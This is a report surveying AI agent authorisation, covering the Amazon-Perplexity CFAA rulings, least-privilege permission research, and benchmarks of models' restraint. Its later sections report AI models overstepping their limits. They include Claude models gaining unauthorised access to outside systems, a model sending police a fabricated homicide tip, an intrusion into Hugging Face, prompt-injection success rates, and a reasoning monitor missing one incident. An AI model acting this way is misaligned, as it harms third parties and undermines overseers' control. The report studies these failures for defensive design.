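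On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which Facebook won against a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

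On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet sends data. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for navigating the page. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool, that the statute concerns access by a person, and that the person accessing Amazon was therefore the customer. *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the Californian claim failed for the same reason, although that statute may define access more broadly.

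The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could have made criminals of ordinary customers who used an agent, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

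The court held only that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing Amazon's site, not that a customer's consent was enough to override Amazon's refusal. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, and the opinion leaves contract and tort claims open. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly, might still break the same statutes.

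This legal reasoning is odd from a security standpoint. It gives an invoice assistant running on a vendor's servers less protection than one running in the clerk's browser, even if both have the same powers and could do the same damage. The browser version may well be harder to contain, because the service has more trouble recognising it.

Amazon has since turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of giving the appeals court a false account of what its own servers do. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, it would undermine the finding that decided the appeal. The case is back in the district court, and as of early December 2026 neither a ruling on the amended complaint nor a final judgment had been reported.

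Amazon also acted against Meta without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. A service can refuse any agent it can detect, whatever the law eventually allows, so the most important rule in practice may be whether agents have to identify themselves.

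### Authority that passes between organisations

An agent at one company may hand work to an agent at another, and then each side has its own users, employer and services. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the government, sort such arrangements by how much governance the parties share:

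| Tier | Who sets the rules | What one organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Act on the whole system alone |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Control its own agents and rely on the agreement for the rest |
| Open environment | No central authority | Control its own agents and depend on public infrastructure |

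Reid and colleagues mainly argue that controls that work in the first tier don't carry over to the others. They want a company to work out where its own authority ends before it deploys anything. Their framework focuses on agents dealing with other agents and treats consumers' agents mostly as background, so it doesn't resolve a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. But it helps explain why that dispute is hard. The two companies have no shared rules for agents, and each has tried to apply its own.

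The tiers matter when a job ends. Suppose the invoice assistant asks a freight company's agent to look into a disputed delivery charge and gives it a token for the order files. The clerk then cancels the job and their company shuts the assistant down, but nobody notifies the freight company's agent. That agent is now an orphan, meaning an agent that keeps running after its supervisor has ended. It may go on reading orders or hand part of the work to another agent.

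Within one company, an administrator with a good inventory could find the orphaned agent and stop it. If the agent runs at the freight company, the company that delegated the work can revoke the agent's token, provided it has a record of issuing one, but only the freight company can stop the agent. A federated agreement could require members to end delegated work on request, but in an open environment there may be nobody to ask. Unix by default assigns an orphaned program to a designated system process, but companies have no shared body to take over each other's orphaned agents.

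Leases, an old technique from distributed computing, would help. The freight company's agent would get authority for a few minutes at a time and lose it unless the assistant kept renewing it. If the assistant were shut down, the agent's authority would expire without anyone having to send a message to revoke it. However, a brief network fault could also cut off legitimate work halfway through.

### Rulings, contracts and protocols

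Another appellate ruling could settle part of the question, most usefully by deciding whether a service's terms bind the company that makes an agent or only the customer who uses it. If the terms bind only the customer, services would have to pursue their own customers, which Amazon seems reluctant to do. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon suspended some accounts at first and then reversed course. The article argues that users may be the more appropriate target, because a principal normally answers for an agent's conduct. It also cites *Ryanair v. Booking*, in which a court allowed a claim that a company could be liable for directing someone else's unauthorized access.

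In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if every site's terms of service can set binding conditions on the tools people use, ordinary users could incur serious liability without knowing it. Yet Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and he sees no easy answer. Negotiated contracts between agent makers and services would be clearer and would move both into something like Reid and colleagues' federated tier, but they would also favour companies large enough to negotiate.

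A protocol could carry all three permissions with each request. If U, E and S are the sets of actions that the user, the employer and the service allow, the agent could do only what lies in all three:

A = U ∩ E ∩ S

Existing mechanisms cover parts of this. Cross App Access conveys the employer's decision and lets the service make its own. An AP2 mandate conveys the user's limits on a purchase. Combining them would mean attaching the task the clerk approved to the company's grant, and the lack of a shared vocabulary for scopes would also make this harder.

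For a company's invoice assistant, the intersection of what all three parties allow seems right. Each party knows something the others don't, and a veto from any of them can only shrink the blast radius. The intersection is harder to defend for consumers, because it would give Amazon the veto it failed to get under the CFAA, whether its reason was preventing fraud or protecting its advertising. One compromise would require agents to identify themselves and services to justify refusing them, but somebody would have to judge the services' reasons. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, leaves open whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents at all.

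## Whether a task has a smallest sufficient set of permissions

The usual advice is to limit an agent's permissions as tightly as its task allows. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that agents have "the minimum permissions required to complete their defined tasks". This assumes that a minimum exists, so that if two sets of permissions are each enough for the task, one of them is smaller.

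Sometimes two sets of permissions are each sufficient for a task, but neither is clearly smaller. Suppose an invoice assistant needs to look up a supplier's account number, and either of two sets would allow it. One lets it read and edit only the supplier list. The other lets it read every company file but change none. The company can't call either set smaller until it decides whether it worries more about an altered account number or a leaked file.

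### How MiniScope computes a minimal grant

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, present a system that works out the minimum automatically. It sits between an agent and the user's accounts and keeps the real credentials. MiniScope first reads each service's documentation to learn which methods, or operations a program can call, each OAuth scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader. It then handles each request in four steps:

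1. **Plan.** The agent submits the calls it intends to make.
2. **Solve.** MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers all of them.
3. **Ask.** If the agent lacks any of those scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
4. **Check.** MiniScope intercepts each call and attaches the real credential only if the agent's scopes permit the call.

The second step is an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let x_v be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_v be the scope's cost, which is the number of methods it allows. MiniScope minimises the total cost

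Σ c_v · x_v

on condition that, for every planned call i, at least one selected scope allows it:

Σ x_v ≥ 1, summing over the scopes v that allow i

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately won't always give the least access overall, because scopes in different branches of the hierarchy can authorise the same method. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised from more than one branch.

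Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. When they had language models choose the scopes instead, the proprietary models matched MiniScope's choice 70–83% of the time and the open-weight models 20–34%. They also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra scopes allowed it to modify and delete mail.

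However, "minimal" here means allowing the fewest methods, and that count can mislead. Google Calendar has one scope for reading events and another for reading only public events. Judging by the names, the public one exposes less, but it allows more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure, and leave which one is best to other research.

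### How Progent avoids the comparison

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the rule-based system that Muruaga compared with his gateway, has finer-grained rules that cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. A rule can therefore allow payments only to a particular account or messages only to a particular person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. A solver, which is a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether

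A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list calls for sending a summary on Slack, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to that recipient. Another email then tries to make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this email fools the model that writes the rules, permission to send email would be an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

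On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. But these tests approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might, so the solver's output did not affect the results. The low attack rates show that the model wrote good rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

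If a new policy removes one permission and adds another, Progent's solver treats the change as an expansion and sends it for approval, so it never has to determine which of two overlapping policies is smaller. This keeps authority from growing unnoticed, but it doesn't establish that the first policy was the smallest possible. The person who gets the request may still have to choose between two policies when neither contains the other.

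### Footprints and antichains

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often that choice arises in real permission systems. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s authorises, according to the company that runs the service. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its authority footprint is everything they authorise together:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over all s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. A grant is sufficient for the task if its footprint covers it:

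T ⊆ A(F)

One grant is smaller than another only if its footprint lies strictly inside the other's. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task's minimal sufficient grants always form an antichain, which is a set of grants in which no footprint contains another. If the antichain has only one member, the task has a unique minimum. The two scopes for looking up a supplier's account number form an antichain of two, because each allows something the other doesn't (edits in one case, reading in the other).

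Xu calls the footprint the blast radius of holding a grant. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the footprint measures permission rather than authority, so it leaves out what other programs do in response.

### Two published permission tables

The data come from tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365. It contains 22,305 endpoint bindings, which link operations to the permissions that allow them. Google's covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs, and 46% of those methods accept any one of several scopes. Google acknowledges in its scope list that many scopes overlap, and advises developers to use one it doesn't classify as sensitive.

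Xu generated the tasks because neither table contains any. Each Google "resource task" contains all the methods for one type of object in an API, and each Graph task groups operations with similar addresses. Xu then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

| Tasks | Number | No unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for an employee | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
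| Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4–4.0% |

The figure for personal accounts rests on only 24 tasks. Xu attributes the large gap between the two companies to Google's finer scopes.

The minimal grants for a task can differ widely in how many operations they authorise. In half of the antichains for Google's resource tasks, the widest grant authorised at least twice as many operations as the narrowest, and in about a sixth it authorised more than ten times as many. One minimal grant for editing a message in Microsoft Teams authorises 6 operations, and another authorises 265.

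For any pair of competing grants, the vendor could fix the problem by offering a permission for only the operations that both allow, which always include the whole task. Xu found that 41–67% of pairs would need only an intermediate permission within an existing area. Most of the rest would need a permission that spans services the vendor keeps separate, and the vendor may have less reason to offer one.

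Long jobs seem to add little to the problem, at least in Google's table. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows in which an agent requested scopes one step at a time and always took the narrowest available. In about 99% of them, the agent ended with the minimum scopes for the whole workflow. Adding scopes as a job proceeds, as MCP does, therefore needn't leave an agent with more than the whole job required.

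### Ranking the BigQuery grants

When neither of two grants' footprints contains the other, a company can still rank the grants by some measure of risk. Xu uses four measures: how many operations a grant authorises, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include any administrative functions.

These measures can disagree. Two minimal grants allow an agent to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service:

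| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorised | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

An agent with "bigquery" can reach fewer services but can do more damage to the data there. The read-only scope lets an agent see much more and change far less. Xu counts 61 of the read-only scope's methods as changes, but the count relies mainly on the type of web request, so it may misclassify some. MiniScope's default cost would favour "bigquery" because it allows fewer methods, whereas a cost based on changes would favour the read-only scope.

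The four measures disagreed about which grant was smaller for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, and for 15.7–23.4% of pairs in Graph's two main modes. In nearly all the other pairs, one grant was smaller on at least one measure and no larger on any, so a company that accepts the four measures could choose easily. Some of the conflicts also look easy to resolve. To list a user's Google Analytics accounts, an agent needs either a read-only scope with 73 methods in three services or an editing scope with 148 methods in two. The measures disagree because the read-only scope covers one more service, but I expect few administrators would pick the editing scope. Hard choices are therefore probably rarer than tasks without a unique minimum.

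Microsoft also rates most Graph permissions from 1 to 4, and in the two main modes this scale gives the same rating to 67.4–74.4% of incomparable pairs. It also ties about 61% of the pairs in which one grant is smaller, so the scale is coarse in general. In one tie, a permission that reaches 355 operations and another that reaches 11 are both rated 4. Xu presents this as a failure to distinguish them, but the rating may be sensible. The narrower permission lets a program create new permission grants, so an agent that held it might be able to give itself or another program much more access than a count of operations shows.

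### How six models chose

Xu also asked six leading models, each from a different company, to choose among grants for 285 Graph tasks. Each list mixed minimal grants with larger ones, and the instruction was to take the grant that gave the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions:

| The model chose | Share of decisions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal grant | 99.0% | No other sufficient grant had a footprint strictly inside this one |
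| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% | It was narrowest by a simple count |
| A grant smallest on all four measures | 66.7% | Nothing on the list beat it on any measure |
| A dominated grant | 22.1% | Another option was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one |

Most of the dominated choices were still minimal. A grant can have lower totals than another on every measure but include an operation the other lacks, so neither footprint contains the other. A benchmark that checks only for minimality, as tests of overreaching models often do, would give these choices full marks.

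In a separate test, every option was minimal. Models that saw only the permissions' names chose the narrowest option 54.6% of the time. When Xu added the number of operations each grant authorised, the rate rose to 79.9%. Three models then chose the narrowest option almost every time, and the other three did so in 53–76% of decisions. So part of the difficulty was missing information, which a company could easily supply.

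The models chose from a prepared list, but a working agent has to write its own request and might ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. So the results don't show how often agents ask for too much in practice.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant. This leaves the choice to someone who can weigh the risks. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and choosing between two long lists of operations is harder than judging a single command. A company could instead decide in advance which measure matters most for each system and have software apply that preference.

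### Exact permissions and alternative plans

The problem would mostly disappear for a fixed list of operations if services could authorise exactly those operations. The grant's footprint would then equal T, the smallest footprint a sufficient grant can have. Capabilities and Progent's rules about arguments are meant to come close to this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving each grant from the user's request. It argues that with OAuth's detailed authorization requests, each call would need its own scope, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step.

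*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that deriving permissions from a request in this way can be ambiguous. It also says that least privilege has to apply to several things, including the tools an agent can see, the arguments it can use, the data that comes back and what it passes to sub-agents. One grant could be tighter than a second on one of these and looser on another, and the field has no agreed way to score the result.

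Even with perfectly exact permissions, a task may not have a single smallest sufficient set, because there may be several ways to do it. To confirm that a manager approved an invoice, the assistant could read the approval on the drive, which requires access to the drive, or email the manager to ask, which requires permission to send mail. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) define the authority a task needs as a family of sets, each sufficient for at least one plan that completes the task, and point out that the family may have no smallest member.

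Their solution is a ceiling, B, which the user fixes when making the grant. If the agent's software proposes a set of powers at time t, the agent gets only the part that lies under the ceiling:

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B

The agent can give up powers freely, and can gain powers under the ceiling if it meets conditions set in the grant, but only the user can raise the ceiling. The agent can therefore change plans without anyone having to identify the single smallest grant. However, the user accepts everything under the ceiling as a possible loss, so the ceiling has to be low enough that the user could tolerate that loss.

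### What real applications request

Many applications ask for more permissions than they seem to need under any reasonable measure. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied the permissions that outside applications request from Microsoft 365. They found more than 8,000 applications but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Each of these asked for between 1 and 32 permissions.

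Since nobody has published the correct permissions for each application, Longo and colleagues compared it with others that do similar work. They sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three anomaly detectors on each topic. All three flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%. To explain these results, the researchers gave each permission a surprise score. If a share p of the N applications in a topic request a permission, the score for an application that requests it is

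S = log(1/p) / log N

This equals 1 if no other application in the topic requests the permission, and 0 if they all do.

The project-management tool monday.com scored 1 for a permission to change how every user in a company logs in. The desk-booking tool Officely requested permission to add or remove people in any chat and to delete any chat message across the whole organisation. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand and judged the unusual permissions excessive or hard to justify in six of them.

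The comparison measures what is normal, which may differ from what is necessary, so it can miss excessive permissions that a whole category of applications requests. It rated HubSpot as ordinary even though HubSpot asked to read Teams conversations, because other notification tools ask for that too. It also flagged two applications, Brochesia and Vizerto, largely because they asked for permissions limited to a particular team or chat, which is good practice but rare.

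An excessive request also doesn't show what an application does with its access. Longo and colleagues examined only the requests and left actual use to later research. *OAuthHub* (2026) ran 11 applications that connect to Google accounts and watched their traffic. Canvas, used for coursework, requested full access to Google Drive but only read from it, so that students could select files to submit. But for closed-source applications, the researchers could see only browser traffic, not what the company's servers did with the token.

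Agents' add-on skills have similar problems. *SkillScope* (2026) found actions that went beyond the user's current task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, a little under 10%. If an action serves no part of the task, a company can remove it without comparing two sufficient sets of permissions. Much of the excess in current systems may be this easy to remove.

### The missing records of use

These studies can't show how often a working agent really has to choose between incomparable grants. Xu's tasks reflect how Microsoft and Google organise their interfaces, and the Google figure gives an obscure API the same weight as a popular one. Gmail's 14 scopes include a set of seven in which none covers another, so agents that mostly handle mail might face this choice more than 3.2% of the time, or less if they mostly repeat a few simple operations that have a unique minimum. Zhu and colleagues invented their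 requests because little public data exists and real requests would expose private information. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also relies on a synthetic dataset.

Permission traces from deployed agents would show how many real tasks have no unique minimum set of permissions. Each trace would need to record what the user asked for, the scopes the agent held, the operations it called and any requests it made for more access. Researchers could then look up the alternatives in the vendors' tables and measure how much they differed and how much of each grant went unused. The service has the log of calls and the agent's provider usually has the task, so they would have to combine their records. Removing the contents of messages and files would protect some privacy, though a list of someone's tasks can itself reveal private information.

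Traces would help less with the BigQuery choice. They could show that agents rarely use the 144 methods that change something, but a manipulated agent might use them anyway. Whether a company should prefer that risk to letting the agent read from 27 services depends on what the company keeps in those services.

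## Whether the model's own restraint counts as a boundary

An agent with the "bigquery" scope can call 144 methods that change something, and it will need none of them on most days. A company might grant the scope anyway because it expects the model not to call those methods. Miller and Shapiro's tighter estimate of authority considers how programs actually behave, so if a model reliably declined to misuse a scope, its restraint could count as a boundary, as a payment service's refusals do. Designers of these systems disagree about whether it should.

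### Muruaga's case for excluding the model

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga argues that "the model must be excluded from its own trust boundary". He treats everything the model reads or writes as untrusted. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only more input text, and the model may fail to follow it or may follow a later instruction instead. A gateway that holds every deletion until someone approves it works regardless of the model's output.

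An agent that can't contact outsiders can't send them documents, even if an attacker manipulates it completely. If it can contact them, the company depends on the model to resist every attempt at manipulation. Muruaga therefore tested his bans on combining powers by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model.

He accepts that his gateway limits which actions an agent can take and in what combinations, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one". If the invoice assistant is allowed to pay a supplier, the gateway doesn't check whether it should wait until the goods arrive.

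### The case for trained judgement

Anthropic stated the other view in September 2026, in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Infrastructure sometimes fails, and what happens next depends on the model. Anthropic still called secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers, and said the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

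Judgement also matters more when nobody can specify the work in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change during a task. Someone or something then has to judge when a change is appropriate. In OpenAI's example, no rule covered the lapsing subscription, but a sensible employee would have asked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took several kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers, with minimal real-world impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while trying out example tasks on random web pages. According to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told not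 to log in, make purchases or make destructive submissions, among other things, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The case supports the claim that written rules leave gaps, but not the claim that a model's judgement fills them, since hardly anyone would need a rule against inventing evidence about a killing.

### Reaching for a broader tool

Before a company relies on models' restraint, the models should at least show it when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have modest privileges and three have more than the task needs. For example, if a user asks about one calendar entry, a broad tool would search the whole workspace, including email and files.

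The agent gets up to five turns. The modest tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. The agent fails if it uses a broad tool before trying every modest one.

Qwen3-8B failed in 64.9% of scenarios and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%. Four other models (MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2) also failed in more than 30%. Kimi K2.5 failed in about 22% and Gemini 3 Flash in about 17%. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in less than 3%.

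The errors caused most of the failures, at least for GPT-5.2. It started with a broad tool in only 5 of its 53 failures. It had first tried one modest tool in 13 of them and two in the other 35. PocketOS's agent fits this pattern, since it hit a credential mismatch and then turned to a token it had found elsewhere.

Ordinary safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, doesn't seem to teach them to choose the narrower of two permitted tools. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Ministral-8B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, yet its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

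Training aimed at the second skill worked better. It rewarded agents for finishing with modest tools and penalised them most for using a broad tool before trying anything else. Qwen3-8B's failure rate dropped from 64.9% to 27%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. Written instructions to prefer modest tools also helped, but less once tools started failing. A 27% failure rate is still too high for a company to rely on the model's restraint to protect anything important.

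### FORTIS and ordinary requests

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested ten mostly newer models on requests about email, online shopping and files, again without an attacker. Their subject was skills, which are written guides to a type of job that also describe its limits. The benchmark has two parts:

- **Choosing a skill.** The model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills. It should pick the least powerful one that can do the job.
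- **Choosing tools.** The model receives one skill's full text and lists the tools it would use. It should stay within the skill's limits.

Every skill and tool has a privilege level from 0 to 4, which the model doesn't see. Some requests are vague about how much access they need, and broad tools are more convenient because they require fewer details.

| Model | Failed when choosing a skill | Failed when choosing tools |
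|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 53.0% |

These rates probably overstate the danger. An empty or unreadable answer counts as a failure, and these make up 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate. In the second part, a model also fails if it lists any tool outside the reference set, even one that can do very little. The scoring is valid only if each request has one smallest answer, and Xu found that real permissions don't always meet that condition. Li and colleagues didn't tell the models to prefer less access. When Xu gave models that instruction and a list of grants, the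 models nearly always chose a minimal grant.

But models also went beyond limits they had just read. When a skill's text stated what the skill permitted and the request came close to that limit, the failure rate reached 96%. This evidence supports Muruaga's refusal to count limits of this kind, such as a sentence in a skill document, as boundaries.

### When a model writes the limits

Even if the model doesn't enforce the limits, the system may still depend on its judgement, because someone has to write the limits for each task. For one-off tasks, a model often writes them, as in Progent. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. A model reads the task, examines the computer's files, and writes a policy for which files the agent may read,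 change or run. Programs then check whether the agent can still finish the task under that policy and whether an attack succeeds.

The policies that leading models wrote often left out permissions the task required and also granted access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files. So a company can't correct them just by asking for stricter or looser ones. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own type of error, either granting too much access or too little.

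Yan and colleagues got better policies by having the model work in two steps. It first simulates the task to list everything the agent might need, then reviews each entry and removes any it can't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model they tested.

### Injected requests and real tools

A model's restraint matters most when someone is trying to defeat it. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers in an isolated environment, with 122 tools for managing systems such as cloud services, databases and email. They combined 100 legitimate requests with malicious ones that a language model had written and justified with plausible reasons.

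| Model | Attacks that succeeded when the agent chose each step as it went | Attacks that succeeded when the agent planned first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the four models, probably because the plan kept them closer to the original request. The models flagged some destructive requests for confirmation, but most attacks still succeeded.

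The test included no defences beyond the models themselves, so it measures only their restraint and doesn't predict results for a company that also has a gateway or narrow tokens. The models it tested are also old by current standards. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, although those attacks may have been easier to recognise.

### How much the results depend on the test

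Gemini 3 Flash failed in about 17% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, on 61.2% of FORTIS's tool choices, and against 94.6% of attacks in the step-by-step test with real tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in under 3% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios but on 56.8% of FORTIS's tool choices. The failure rate depends so much on the test that no single figure can describe how far a company should trust a model.

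Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 come closer to testing authority, because they include actions the user hasn't authorised at all. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) describes a way to turn real situations into sandboxed test tasks. Each design sets out the assigned task, the limits on the agent's authority, two routes through the task, and the point at which the agent comes under pressure from the situation. Researchers can then change one feature of a finished task while keeping the structure of its limits, which could help show what leads an agent to overstep them.

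*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 648 tasks, each with a slow permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. The most capable models exceeded their authorization at rates of 43% to 61%, and the rate rose with capability. The tasks could usually be completed within the limits, since at least one run did so on 86% of those analysed.

That trend contrasts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which several of the more capable models did best. Both could be true, because a stronger model may be better at recognising that a modest tool is enough and also better at finding a shortcut when the permitted route is tedious. If so, companies can't rely on greater capability alone to solve the problem.

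### The 2026 disclosures

Two company reports describe what models have done outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to OpenAI models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

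Both companies' models were running with some safeguards switched off and were instructed to behave like attackers in the tests. Anthropic considers its September incidents unlikely to recur in ordinary use. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an invoice assistant would keep pursuing a task after it should have stopped, but they do show that a model can.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems. Its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe, which is a problem for any company that wants to rely on such tests when deciding what access to grant.

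The incidents give mixed evidence on whether better information would help. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A second model can also make the same mistake as the first. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to the same mistaken conclusion that the systems were simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion similarly calls for security controls that are independent of one another.

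### Tempting tests and small rates

Defenders of trained judgement can reply that nearly all of these tests are designed to tempt the model with an unnecessary tool, a forbidden shortcut or an attack, whereas most real tasks include none of these. Figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, show how large the difference might be. According to a summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model took destructive actions in 18–25% of runs in one stress test. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved getting around a restriction. The gap is very wide, although the two figures measure different behaviours.

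The September investigation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. But in most of those transcripts the model may have had no chance to reach an outside system, and a Claude model did much of the checking.

Small rates still matter for an agent that acts often. If p is the chance that one action breaks a limit, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is:

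1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and p, the chance that any one action is a violation, is 0.01%. The chance of at least one violation a day is then about 63%. The monitoring figure was an upper limit, so the true rate could be much lower. Most violations would probably be minor, and they may cluster in a few difficult tasks. But a company that accepts this risk for edits to a draft might not accept it for payments.

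An average rate is even less useful against an attacker, who can keep trying until something works.

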